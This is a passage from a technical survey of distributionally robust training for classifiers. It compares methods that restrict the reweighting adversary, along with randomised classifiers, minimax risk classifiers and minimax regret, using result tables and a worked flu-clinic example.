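They then tested this on CelebA and MultiNLI, which the experiments on large networks also used, and on FDCL18, a collection of tweets labelled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. Their robust training minimises the highest loss of any category, which is the category objective with an unlimited radius. In one run, the categories combined the label with the feature that misleads the model, such as gender for CelebA. In another, each category mixed several of these combinations. They always measured percentage accuracy on the worst of the correct groups.

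| Dataset | Ordinary training | Right categories | Wrong categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 |
| FDCL18 | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 |

With the wrong categories, robust training again does about as well as ordinary training, although none of the conditions of the theorems holds.

The bad categories for CelebA and MultiNLI were designed to be as unhelpful as possible. One CelebA category, for example, contained 65,487 dark-haired men and no blond ones. The tweets are a better guide to ordinary mistakes, because their bad categories were the four varieties of English that a classifier had detected, without the labels, and a sensible user might try that grouping first. An automatic method that sorted the tweets into eight clusters by meaning did no better, at 32.8%.

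Zhou and colleagues propose letting the adversary reweight both the categories and, within limits that depend on the category's size, the examples inside each one. This restores some of the freedom that Hu and colleagues had taken away from the adversary. When the categories were wrong, the method raised accuracy on the worst group to 82.9% on CelebA, 75.3% on MultiNLI and 48.4% on FDCL18. However, the researchers selected their models by accuracy on the correct groups in the validation data, so they still needed the right categories for part of the data.

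A user may also leave out a category. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, study robust training that minimises the highest loss among the groups the user has named. They prove that any division of the data into two or more groups contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either the ordinary solution also solves the incomplete robust problem or some robust solution does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does.

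With two groups, ordinary training has the lowest average loss over both, so any model that does better on the named group must do worse on the other. If the clinic names only adults, robust training picks the lopsided rule, as ordinary training does, and the error rate on children is 72%. If it names only children, robust training picks the even rule, and the error rate on adults rises from 2% to 10%.

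The result guarantees only that such a group exists, so omitting some other group may do no harm. It also concerns groups left out of the objective, whereas in the method of Hu and colleagues every example has a category, so an overlooked group ends up inside a larger one. Either way, the user has to know the relevant groups before training. Gourabathina and colleagues doubt that this is realistic in medicine, citing COVID-19, where the patient groups that mattered changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment.

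## Restricting the adversary without known categories

When the relevant groups are unknown, a user can still restrict how the adversary reweights the data. If the weights must follow some pattern across the data, the adversary usually can't give every mistake the same extra weight. The 0-1 theorem then doesn't apply, and robust training may choose a different classifier from ordinary training.

### A generative model as the adversary

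Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the ball with the distributions that a neural network can produce. The network is a generative model, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible labelled example. Their method, P-DRO (parametric DRO), solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\psi:\ \mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)\le\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q_\psi}[\ell_\theta(x,y)],$$

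where $\theta$ are the classifier's parameters and $\psi$ the adversary's. For text, the adversary is a language model that scores a sentence together with its label. Such a model tends to give similar sentences similar probabilities, so it can hardly make one misclassified sentence more likely without doing the same for others like it.

Michel and colleagues first fit the language model to the training data to get a starting model $q_0$. At each later step they draw real training examples, weight each loss by $q_\psi/q_0$ and take a gradient step on the classifier. The classifier therefore never trains on generated text, and its first step is ordinary training because the weights start at 1. They update the adversary at the same time, with a penalty of strength $\tau$ in place of the hard KL limit. Under this penalty, an unrestricted adversary would weight each example roughly in proportion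 to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, as it would over the KL ball, so they fit the language model to the training data with those weights.

If P-DRO's language model could fit the weighted data perfectly, it would reproduce the worst case over the full KL ball, and the robust classifier would again coincide with the empirical risk minimizer. P-DRO differs from robust training over the ball only because its language model does not fit the weighted data perfectly.

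One test of P-DRO used film reviews altered by putting "so ," in front of 95% of the negative ones and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier that only looks for this prefix is right 95% of the time, but it fails on negative reviews without the prefix and positive reviews with it. Ordinary training produced such a classifier, with 95.1% average accuracy and 2.2% on the worst of the four groups formed by label and prefix. P-DRO reached 35.0% on the worst group, but its average accuracy was 11 points lower.

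Accuracy on the worst validation group depended heavily on when training stopped. Michel and colleagues stored the adversaries from throughout training and chose the classifier whose highest validation loss against any of them was lowest. This gave 32% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 0% when stopping at the lowest ordinary error and 51% when using the true groups to decide when to stop.

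### A network that outputs the weights

P-DRO needs a generative model that can compute exact probabilities, which was too slow for images. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, let a network output the weights directly. Their RP-DRO (ratio-based P-DRO) sets $r_\psi(x,y) \propto \exp(f_\psi(x,y))$, where $f_\psi$ can be any network with a single output, and solves

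$$\min_\theta\ \max_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_p[r_\psi\,\ell_\theta] - \tau\,\mathbb{E}_p[r_\psi\log r_\psi].$$

The weights have to average 1 over the data, and computing that average at every step would take a lot of computation. The method instead normalises the weights within each small batch and updates both networks at once. With a batch of one, the single example would get weight 1, which is the same as ordinary training, but results were stable for batches of 16 or more.

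In the clinic example, the adversary's strength can depend on the form of $f_\psi$. With a KL limit of 0.5, the fever rule's worst-case error over the full ball is 60%, and the adversary puts weight 3.8 on both kinds of mistake. Suppose instead that $f_\psi$ is a linear function of fever and flu. If it gives more weight to patients without flu than to those with it among the feverish, it must do the same among patients without a fever, so it can't raise the weight on both kinds of mistake together. Its best attack puts weight 5.1 on feverish patients without flu, 0.08 on flu patients without a fever and 0.63 on everyone else. This gives an error of 47%, and the distribution looks rather like a winter in which another virus causes most fevers. Against "flu for nobody", which is wrong on exactly the flu patients, the linear adversary reaches 76% error, the same as the unrestricted one.

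A network with a few hidden units can represent the first pattern as well, and then the full ball's worst case is back.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, both in percent. FDCL18 is the collection of tweets from the experiments on wrong categories, and "known groups" means training with the true groups. The other methods did not use group labels, even to choose models.

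| Method | Film reviews | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 / 95.1 | 19.6 / 81.6 | 68.3 / 89.2 | 40.3 / 95.9 |
| KL ball | 28.1 / 92.5 | 17.5 / 81.2 | 72.2 / 90.5 | 43.3 / 95.7 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 / 84.2 | 30.3 / 79.9 | – | – |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 / 86.6 | 53.5 / 76.6 | 73.5 / 90.2 | 55.8 / 93.1 |
| Known groups | 67.7 / 77.9 | 55.2 / 72.4 | 85.6 / 89.1 | 89.2 / 92.6 |

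RP-DRO nearly matches training with known groups on the tweets but falls 33 points short of it on CelebA. On Waterbirds, its lead over the KL ball is smaller than the variation between runs.

Michel and colleagues also found that RP-DRO did better when they selected checkpoints by the 0-1 loss instead of cross-entropy. If the adversary could use the full ball, this criterion would pick the checkpoint with the lowest ordinary error, so it is informative only because the saved adversaries are restricted.

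### Label noise and the strength of the adversary

The adversary in an f-divergence ball gives mislabelled examples high weights. A network adversary is less prone to this because it has to find a pattern in the examples before it can weight them, and random errors have less of a pattern. Michel and colleagues tested this on the film reviews by replacing labels with random ones. At 10% noise, the average accuracy of robust training over the balls fell from about 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO lost about 5 points. At 50% noise, all methods fell to chance.

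The experiments covered only one setting of each method and used the true groups in the validation data to pick the models. There is also reason to expect incomplete protection, because the adversary has access to the label. A network that can classify sentiment could detect a glowing review marked "negative" and give it a high weight.

The training procedure may do more than the network to keep it from doing so. In a small synthetic problem, Michel and colleagues let the adversary take several steps for each step of the classifier. Worst-group accuracy fell with more steps, and it fell further with larger adversaries. So solving the stated problem more accurately made the classifier less robust. RP-DRO is therefore hard to interpret as protection against a definite set of shifts, since the set that matters depends on how fast the adversary learns.

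### Mistakes that a simple model can find

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use a much weaker adversary on purpose. They want a model to work well for groups defined by race or sex when the data record neither. Their adversary is a model $f_\phi(x,y)$ with outputs between 0 and 1 that sees only the features and the label, and a linear one worked best on their small datasets. It gives example $i$ the weight

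$$\lambda_i = 1 + \frac{n\,f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

Every example keeps a weight of at least 1, and the average weight is 2. The classifier therefore minimises the sum of its ordinary loss and its average loss in the region the adversary chooses, with no radius to set.

An adversary that could select any set of examples would select the misclassified ones. For every classifier that makes any mistake, the objective under the 0-1 loss would then be half the ordinary error plus a half, so it would again rank classifiers by ordinary error. A linear adversary can isolate clustered mistakes better than scattered ones, so it mostly penalises clustered mistakes.

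Lahoti and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. They compared their method with robust training against every subset above a minimum size, tuned for overall AUC. The table gives the AUC for the smallest group, then the lowest AUC of any group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Every large subset | Adversarial reweighting |
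|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.875 / 0.867 | 0.933 / 0.869 | 0.942 / 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.824 / 0.790 | 0.729 / 0.683 | 0.832 / 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.774 / 0.674 | 0.704 / 0.616 | 0.785 / 0.658 |

The gains are modest except for the smallest group on Adult, and on COMPAS the worst group did slightly worse than under ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the gains depend on how well the features and label predict group membership, which a user can check with some group-labeled data. They trained a linear model to predict race from the features and label. Its accuracy was 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These figures are only a rough guide, because a large majority group would raise them by itself. The researchers promise no gains for a group that the features carry no information about.

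Noisy labels hurt this method too. On Adult with some labels flipped, it did about as well as the comparison method until the share of wrong labels passed 20%, the minimum subset size set for the comparison method. Above 20%, the comparison method got much worse.

### An adversary that reweights only inputs

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, take away the adversary's access to labels altogether. It may pick any subpopulation of inputs that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the data, but the label probabilities at each input stay fixed. The worst-case loss is

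$$\inf_\eta\ \left\{\frac{1}{\alpha_0}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell\,|\,x]-\eta\bigr)_+\right]+\eta\right\},$$

which is the CVaR of the average loss at each input. The CVaR of the loss itself has the same formula with $\ell$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[\ell\,|\,x]$.

At the clinic with $\alpha_0 = 0.25$, the ordinary CVaR adversary puts weight 4 on every mistake, and the fever rule's worst-case error is 64%. An adversary that reweights only inputs can at worst put all its weight on feverish patients, 30% of whom are misdiagnosed. This restriction breaks the premise of the 0-1 theorem because a correctly diagnosed patient and a misdiagnosed one with the same symptoms must get the same weight.

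Restricting the adversary this way leaves its problem without a usable closed form. Over an f-divergence ball, the best weights are a known function of each example's loss. Under the restriction, they are a known function of the average loss at each input, which is unobserved. If every patient's record is unique, the data contain one label per input, and the only direct estimate of the average loss there is the loss on that label. Using this estimate turns the problem back into ordinary CVaR.

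Where several people can label the same input, one can average their labels. The error of the estimated worst case then shrinks like $n^{-1/2} + m^{-1/2}$ for $n$ inputs with $m$ labels each. A patient can't have flu ten independent times, so for such data Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong assume instead that the average loss is smooth, changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. In the version that worked best in their experiments, the adversary's weights $h$ must satisfy

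$$h(x_i) - h(x_j) \le L\,\|x_i - x_j\| \quad\text{for all } i, j,$$

along with a limit on their size. A patient with a surprising diagnosis can then get a high weight only if similar patients do too. The dual problem is convex for a convex loss and a linear model, but it has an extra variable for every pair of examples, or 25 million for 5,000 patients.

When the constant $L$ is 0, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary training. As $L$ grows without limit, the adversary can again weight each example separately, which for the 0-1 loss gives the same decisions as ordinary training. As with the number of categories, only intermediate values can change which classifier has the lowest worst-case error.

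The method's guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input variables grows. With ten, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/11}$, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. The method did much better in simulations than this bound suggests. With 50 input variables and more than 1,000 examples, it beat both ordinary training and ordinary CVaR-type training.

The COMPAS test data were split in two by each of seven attributes, such as sex or age, and the error was measured on the worse half. With ordinary training, this error was about 38% for most attributes. Robust training with unrestricted weights raised it by 1 to 11 percentage points. Reweighting only inputs, with $L = 0.001$, lowered it relative to ordinary training by 1.1 to 2.6 points for six attributes and raised it by 0.4 for the seventh, with margins of error of about a point. The main benefit of restricting the adversary was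 avoiding the increase in error that unrestricted weights caused.

The Bayes classifier stays optimal when only the inputs change, so none of this can help if training already finds that classifier. The set also excludes any change in the label probabilities at a given input, such as the change caused by the new virus. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong provide a variant for hidden factors of this kind, in which the user sets a bound on how much such a factor could change the average loss at any input. A bound of zero gives the method above, and an infinite bound gives the unrestricted adversary.

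### An adversary that moves inputs

In a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the adversary can move the inputs themselves, by an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$. In most work on classification, labels can't change. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, calculate the worst-case error for a finite dataset. The adversary gains nothing by moving examples that are already wrong, so it takes correct examples, nearest to the decision boundary first, and pushes them across until the budget runs out. For small $\varepsilon$ this gives

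$$e + \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta},$$

where $e$ is the ordinary error and $\eta$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified example.

Of the clinic's 100 patients with recorded temperatures, 70 were at 37.0 °C and 30 at 38.5 °C. Predicting flu above 37.75 °C or above 37.2 °C gives the same 16 mistakes, so every f-divergence ball gives the two rules the same worst-case error. If the adversary can instead move temperatures by 0.06 °C on average, the worst-case error is 16% + 0.06/0.75 = 24% for the first rule and 16% + 0.06/0.2 = 46% for the second. A thermometer that reads slightly high would add many errors under the second rule and almost none under the first.

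At small radii, the robust solution is therefore the classifier with the widest margin among those with the lowest ordinary error. At larger radii, it can have a higher ordinary error. "Flu for nobody" misclassifies 28% of patients at any radius, because it never predicts flu, whatever the temperature. Once the average movement exceeds 0.09 °C, its worst-case error is lower than the 37.75 °C rule's, so robust training selects it, which lowers accuracy by 12 points but protects against faulty thermometers.

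None of these balls contains either of the changes that the clinic worried about at the start, because moving inputs while keeping labels fixed can't change the share of patients with flu, however large the radius. That share starts at 28%, and the new referrals raise it to 46% while the new virus lowers it to 19%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) includes a parameter in its distance that allows labels to change with a stated penalty, but the user then has to decide how many degrees of temperature one wrong diagnosis is worth.

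Training on a surrogate loss is also a problem here. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball always ranks classifiers in the same order as the worst-case error only if the loss is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss, plus a constant for each label. For a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, the paper also shows that a classifier with a worst-case error near 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one with a worst-case error of zero.

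The mechanism doesn't require any movement. A classifier that is barely right on every example, with a margin of 0.001, has a logistic loss of 0.693. One that is barely wrong on 99% of examples and confidently right on the remaining 1% has a lower loss, 0.687. These cases are extreme, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained image classifiers that loss and accuracy rank in opposite orders.

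The worst-case error over a Wasserstein ball is also harder to certify. Over an f-divergence ball, it can be computed from the ordinary error. Over a Wasserstein ball, it depends on the distance from each example to the nearest misclassified input, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Le and colleagues use an attack to search for nearby misclassified inputs, so they may underestimate the worst-case error but cannot overestimate it.

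### Moving and reweighting together

*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) combines the two kinds of adversary. The distance from $p$ to a new distribution $q$ is the cheapest way to get there by first reweighting the data and then moving inputs:

$$D_f^c(q\|p) = \inf_{\nu}\ \bigl\{D_f(\nu\|p) + C(\nu, q)\bigr\},$$

where $C$ is the cost of moving from the reweighted data $\nu$ to $q$. In training, one looks for the worst input near each example and gives more weight to the examples for which that input has a high loss. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove that the best worst-case loss on a sample approaches that on the true distribution as the sample grows. They also report that adding the weights had improved on several standard methods of training against small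 input changes.

With the 0-1 loss, the coincidence partly returns. A common choice is to let the adversary move each input up to a distance $\beta$ without penalty, but no further. Let $e_\beta$ be the share of examples that are wrong or can become wrong within that distance. The adversary reweights the data to make these examples as common as the divergence allows, so the worst-case error is $W(e_\beta)$, where $W$ is the same function as before. Below saturation, the classifier with the lowest $e_\beta$ has the lowest worst-case error at every divergence radius, so the reweighting doesn't affect which classifier is chosen. For $\beta = 0.5$ °C, $e_\beta$ is 16% for the clinic's 37.75 °C rule and 79% for the 37.2 °C rule.

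The two rules differ because of the distance to the boundary, and the f-divergence creates no further difference. The argument fails for a surrogate loss. It also fails if the adversary may move further than $\beta$ for a penalty, since the loss minus the penalty can then take more than two values. Birrell and Shen's guarantees also cover such soft limits.

### What the user has to know

None of these methods asks for a list of categories, but each of them replaces it with some other assumption about the shift.

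| What the adversary may do | What the user must supply | If that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose weights through a network | The network, its learning speed and a penalty | Too strong an adversary approaches the full ball, and worst-group accuracy falls |
| Choose weights through a simple model | Features that reveal the groups | No gain for hidden groups, as on COMPAS |
| Reweight inputs only | A smallest group size, a smoothness constant and stable label probabilities | A new virus falls outside the set |
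| Move inputs | A distance and a radius | Changes in the share of each label fall outside the set, and a large radius can favour a constant rule |

Of these choices, the smoothness constant $L$ needs the least careful tuning. In simulations by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, training against an adversary that reweights only the inputs worked better than training against an unrestricted one over several orders of magnitude of $L$. It also helped when they trained on red wines and predicted the quality of white ones, a shift that no reweighting of the red wines could produce.

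A Wasserstein ball needs a radius. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* favours this kind of set over another robust method when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. It analyses general losses and tests them on inventory problems, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

Several recent methods try to recover the categories from the data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) pairs each label with clusters of similar examples and treats the pairs as groups. *ProME* (2026) builds substitute groups for training but uses the true groups on validation data to select the model. A user of a method like ProME needs fewer group labels but must still know which groups to label.

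Even correct groups may not make a classifier robust. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that existing robust methods got much worse after modest changes to how a minority group's members were split between the training and test data. It therefore lets the adversary change the contents of each group as well as its size. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also addresses both kinds of change and reports better worst-group predictions with and without group labels in training.

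## Randomised classifiers and regret

The 0-1 theorem assumes deterministic predictions and an objective that measures loss. Even with the whole f-divergence ball, the theorem no longer applies if the classifier randomises its predictions or if training minimises regret, which is how much the loss exceeds the lowest loss any model could achieve on the same distribution.

### Drawing from several models

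*Boosted CVaR Classification* gives an example with five models. Each classifies 90% of examples correctly, and at least four of the five are right on every example. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at level 0.1. A classifier that picks one of the five uniformly at random for each prediction has an expected loss of 0.2 on half the examples and 0 on the other half, so its CVaR at the same level is 0.2.

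| | One model | Random draw from five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 10% | 10% |
| Worst case, Pearson, δ = 0.5 | 31% | 17% |
| Worst case, KL, δ = 0.5 | 50% | 19% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 40% | 20% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100% | 20% |

Two randomised classifiers with the same ordinary error can have different worst-case errors, which is impossible for deterministic classifiers. If a sixth model is 91% accurate, ordinary training picks it, even though its CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.9. Among randomised classifiers, the one with the lowest ordinary error therefore need not have the lowest CVaR.

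A random draw is never worse than its ingredients are on average. Under any weights $r$, the error of the draw is the average of the models' errors, and the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima:

$$\max_r \sum_t \lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}_p[r\,\ell_t] \;\le\; \sum_t \lambda_t \max_r \mathbb{E}_p[r\,\ell_t],$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the probability of drawing model $t$ and $\ell_t$ is its loss. The two sides are equal only if a single set of weights is the worst case for every model. If the five models all failed on the same 10% of examples, drawing among them would gain nothing.

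The example overstates the benefit of randomisation, though. At least four of the five models are right on every example, so a deterministic majority vote is right on all of them. Randomising helps most where no vote is right on every example.

### The coin flip

With two labels, a coin flip has an expected loss of ½ on every example. Its error is therefore 50% on every distribution, whatever the shares of the two classes and however large the ball. Any deterministic rule with a worst-case error above 50% loses to it. At a radius of 0.5, this happens once the ordinary error exceeds 21% for a Pearson ball or 10% for a KL ball. For CVaR the threshold is $\alpha/2$. (With ten labels a random guess guarantees only 90% error, so the comparison matters less.)

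The fever rule's worst-case error over the KL ball of radius 0.5 is 60%. A coin flip has a worst-case error of 50%, which is the lowest any rule can achieve because the ball contains a distribution on which half of the feverish patients and half of the others have flu. The coin flip is optimal because the radius is large enough to include that distribution, but it would not be a sensible way to diagnose flu.

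At smaller radii, a smaller amount of randomisation can help slightly. Over the Pearson ball of radius 0.5, the best randomised rule predicts flu with probability 81% for a feverish patient and never for anyone else. It lowers the worst-case error from 41.9% to 41.0% but raises the ordinary error from 16% to 18.3%.

The gain is larger if the user can also describe the shift. If other viruses can lower the share of feverish patients who have flu to 20%, the fever rule errs on up to 31% of patients and predicting "flu for nobody" errs on up to 28%. A rule that tosses a coin for feverish patients and predicts no flu for the rest errs on 0.5 × 30% + 7% = 22%, whatever that share is. In a normal winter, its error is 6 points higher than the fever rule's, which is half the increase from "flu for nobody". Its worst-case error is 6 points lower than that of "flu for nobody".

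### Boosted CVaR classification

How should one find models that make different mistakes? Zhai and colleagues start from a relationship between CVaR and LPBoost, an older boosting algorithm that combines many models by solving a linear program. LPBoost picks the probabilities $\lambda_t$ and a target $\rho$ for the share of correct votes. Examples may miss the target by $\psi_i$, at a cost:

$$\max_{\lambda,\rho,\psi\ge 0}\ \rho - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i \psi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t \lambda_t\,(1-\ell_{t,i}) \ge \rho - \psi_i .$$

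Let $\bar\ell_i = \sum_t\lambda_t\ell_{t,i}$ be the expected loss on example $i$, and let $\eta = 1-\rho$. The smallest allowed value of $\psi_i$ is $(\bar\ell_i - \eta)_+$, so the objective becomes $1 - \bigl(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_i(\bar\ell_i-\eta)_+\bigr)$. Minimising the expression in brackets over $\eta$ gives the CVaR of the expected losses. LPBoost's optimal value is therefore one minus the lowest CVaR that any randomised classifier over the models can achieve.

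The dual of the linear program explains the boosting. The lowest CVaR also equals

$$\max_{r}\ \min_t\ \frac1N\sum_i r_i\,\ell_{t,i},$$

where $r$ ranges over the weights that average 1 and lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$. So if the learner can find a model with error at most $g$ for every such set of weights, some random draw has a CVaR of at most $g$. In the five-model example, the adversary's best choice is a weight of 2 on every example that some model gets wrong. Each model then errs on 20%.

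Their algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, takes the weights on the examples from AdaBoost and the probabilities of the models from LPBoost:

1. Give every example the same weight.
2. Train a model on the weighted data.
3. Multiply the weight of each example it gets wrong by a fixed factor, and rescale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds, then solve the linear program for the probabilities.

If each model misclassifies at most a fraction $g$ of its weighted data, the standard analysis of such updates bounds the CVaR after $T$ rounds by $g + \sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)/(2T)}$ for a suitable factor. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 rounds, the second term is 0.11. If the labels of the hard examples are noise, $g$ is large, because no model does well on data that consist mostly of them. Networks that fit every training example make $g$ zero on the training data, but the weights then never change because there are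 no mistakes to update on.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. It gave better tail performance than methods that train a deterministic model. A plot of CVaR error against $\alpha$ is the natural way to read such results. A deterministic model's CVaR error is 100% for every $\alpha$ below its ordinary error, whereas a randomised classifier's can be lower in that range. At $\alpha = 1$ the CVaR error equals the ordinary error, and a randomised classifier can't have a lower ordinary error than the best of the models it draws from.

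At that end of the curve, the majority does worse. Flipping a coin for feverish patients made the clinic perform worse in a normal winter, and boosting for the worst 10% of examples can likewise reduce accuracy on the other 90%.

Applicants can also game a random rule by applying repeatedly. If a bank's classifier wrongly approves a certain fraudulent application with probability 20%, someone who submits it five times gets through with probability 67%. The bank can prevent this by fixing the draw for each applicant, but its rule is then deterministic again, so the guarantee has to be rechecked.

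### What one draw guarantees

Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, show how much a randomised classifier's guarantee can change if the user draws one model and keeps it. The goal is a classifier that does well on each of $k$ distributions. Suppose there are $k$ models, where model $i$ is wrong only on input $x_i$, and distribution $i$ consists entirely of $x_i$. Drawing a model uniformly at random for each prediction gives an expected error of $1/k$ on every distribution. But if the user keeps the first model drawn, it has an error of 100% on one of the distributions.

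Making a separate random draw for each input and keeping it fixed often avoids this, because the effects of chance average out over many inputs. Larsen and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm for shifts where the label probabilities at each input are the same in every distribution, as with the clinic's new referrals. The algorithm finds the inputs that each have high probability and treats them separately, because the effects of chance don't average out there.

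When label probabilities differ between distributions, finding the best deterministic classifier becomes computationally hard. In the hard cases, the distributions come in pairs with the same inputs and opposite labels. A coin flip is 50% accurate on every distribution. A deterministic classifier can match this only by predicting each label for exactly half the inputs in every pair, and finding such a split is NP-hard, even if the learner knows all the distributions.

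*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) proves that a deterministic predictor needs polynomially more examples than a randomised one when predicted probabilities have to be right on average under a whole family of tests. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies people who alter their features to get a better decision. In that setting, the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best deterministic one and is sometimes more accurate, so randomness isn't always a weakness when people try to game a rule.

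### Minimax risk classifiers

Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, let the classifier be any rule at all, randomised or not, and minimise the worst-case 0-1 loss directly, without a surrogate. They also replace the ball with a set that averages of chosen features define:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\,q : |\mathbb{E}_q[\Phi(x,y)] - \tau| \le \lambda\,\}.$$

Here $\Phi$ lists the features of an input and its label, $\tau$ holds their averages in the training data, and $\lambda$ holds a tolerance for each. The minimax problem over all rules reduces to a convex problem with one coefficient per feature. The resulting rule gives each label a probability that depends on a linear score, and picks a label uniformly at random where no label's score is high enough.

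For two labels, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, take simple classification rules $h_j(x) = \pm1$ as the features, and the solution is easy to read:

$$P(\text{label } y \text{ at } x) = \tfrac12 + y\sum_j \mu_j h_j(x).$$

The coefficients $\mu_j$ must keep the sum between −½ and ½. If they are all zero, the rule is a coin flip with a guaranteed error of ½.

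Suppose the clinic uses two such rules, the fever rule and "flu for nobody". The set then contains every distribution on which each rule's error rate is within some tolerance of its training value, 16% for the fever rule and 28% for the other. The new virus changes these rates to 25% and 19%, so a tolerance of 9 points is just enough to include it. The solution is then the plain fever rule, with a guaranteed error of at most 25%, which is its actual error after the virus. The smallest Pearson ball that includes the virus gave a guarantee of 29%. Once the tolerance reaches 34 points, the fever rule's error could be 50%, and the coin flip becomes the solution.

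At moderate tolerances the answer is again the ordinary one, this time because the constraint limits the error of the fever rule itself, and the adversary can't weight that rule's mistakes freely.

By default the method guards against sampling noise. If $\lambda$ is a confidence interval for the feature averages, the true distribution lies in the set with the corresponding probability, and when it does, the minimax value is an upper bound on the error. With rich enough features and a suitably shrinking $\lambda$, the error converges to that of the Bayes classifier. *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees* (2025) extends the approach to distributions that change over time by estimating feature averages from samples of several related tasks.

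Mazuelas and colleagues also find that if the set contains only distributions with exactly the training inputs, so that only the labels can change, the minimax problem becomes ordinary training with a particular surrogate loss and a penalty on the coefficients.

Always predicting the most probable label makes a randomised classifier deterministic and at most doubles its error on any distribution. If the randomised classifier gives the wrong label probability at least ½ on an example, its expected loss there is at least ½, while the deterministic version's loss is at most 1. Otherwise the deterministic version predicts correctly and its loss is 0.

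Mazuelas and Álvarez focus on mislabelled data, a weak point of robust training over KL balls. Their cap on the sum limits the influence of any single example. They prove that the error bound rises in proportion to the share of wrong labels, even if an adversary chose which labels to flip.

The approach is computationally demanding because its linear program has $2^K-1$ constraints per training example for $K$ classes, or 1,023 for ten classes. Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025), in *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, add only the relevant constraints and features, which makes training up to 10 times faster in general and around 100 times faster with many classes. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) extends the framework to other losses.

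### Subtracting what no model could avoid

Minimax regret keeps the user's set of distributions and changes the objective. Agarwal and Zhang define the regret of a model $f$ on a distribution $q$ as its average loss minus the lowest average loss in the model class:

$$\text{Regret}_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ell(f)] - \inf_{f'} \mathbb{E}_q[\ell(f')].$$

Minimax regret optimization picks the model whose highest regret over the set of distributions is lowest. A noisy distribution raises every model's loss, but subtracting the infimum removes the part that no model could avoid.

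Their example has two distributions of a number between 0 and 1. Under the first, the number is always 0.1. Under the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to forecast the number with squared error, and the only available forecasts are 0.3 and 0.6.

| | Forecast 0.3 | Forecast 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first distribution | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Loss on the second distribution | 0.29 | 0.26 |
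| Highest loss | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Regret on the first distribution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Regret on the second distribution | 0.03 | 0 |
| Highest regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Robust training yields a forecast of 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 on the noisy distribution, where even the best possible forecast, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. But it raises the loss by 0.21 on the distribution that a model could have fitted.

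Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that counts against their own criterion, minimax regret. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and 0.51 on one distribution and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. Robust training picks the third model. The highest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret picks the second, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than the third's on the first distribution and 0.5 higher on the other. This happens because the first model, despite doing worst on the second distribution, sets the baseline for regret on the first with a loss of 0, and neither of the others comes close to that.

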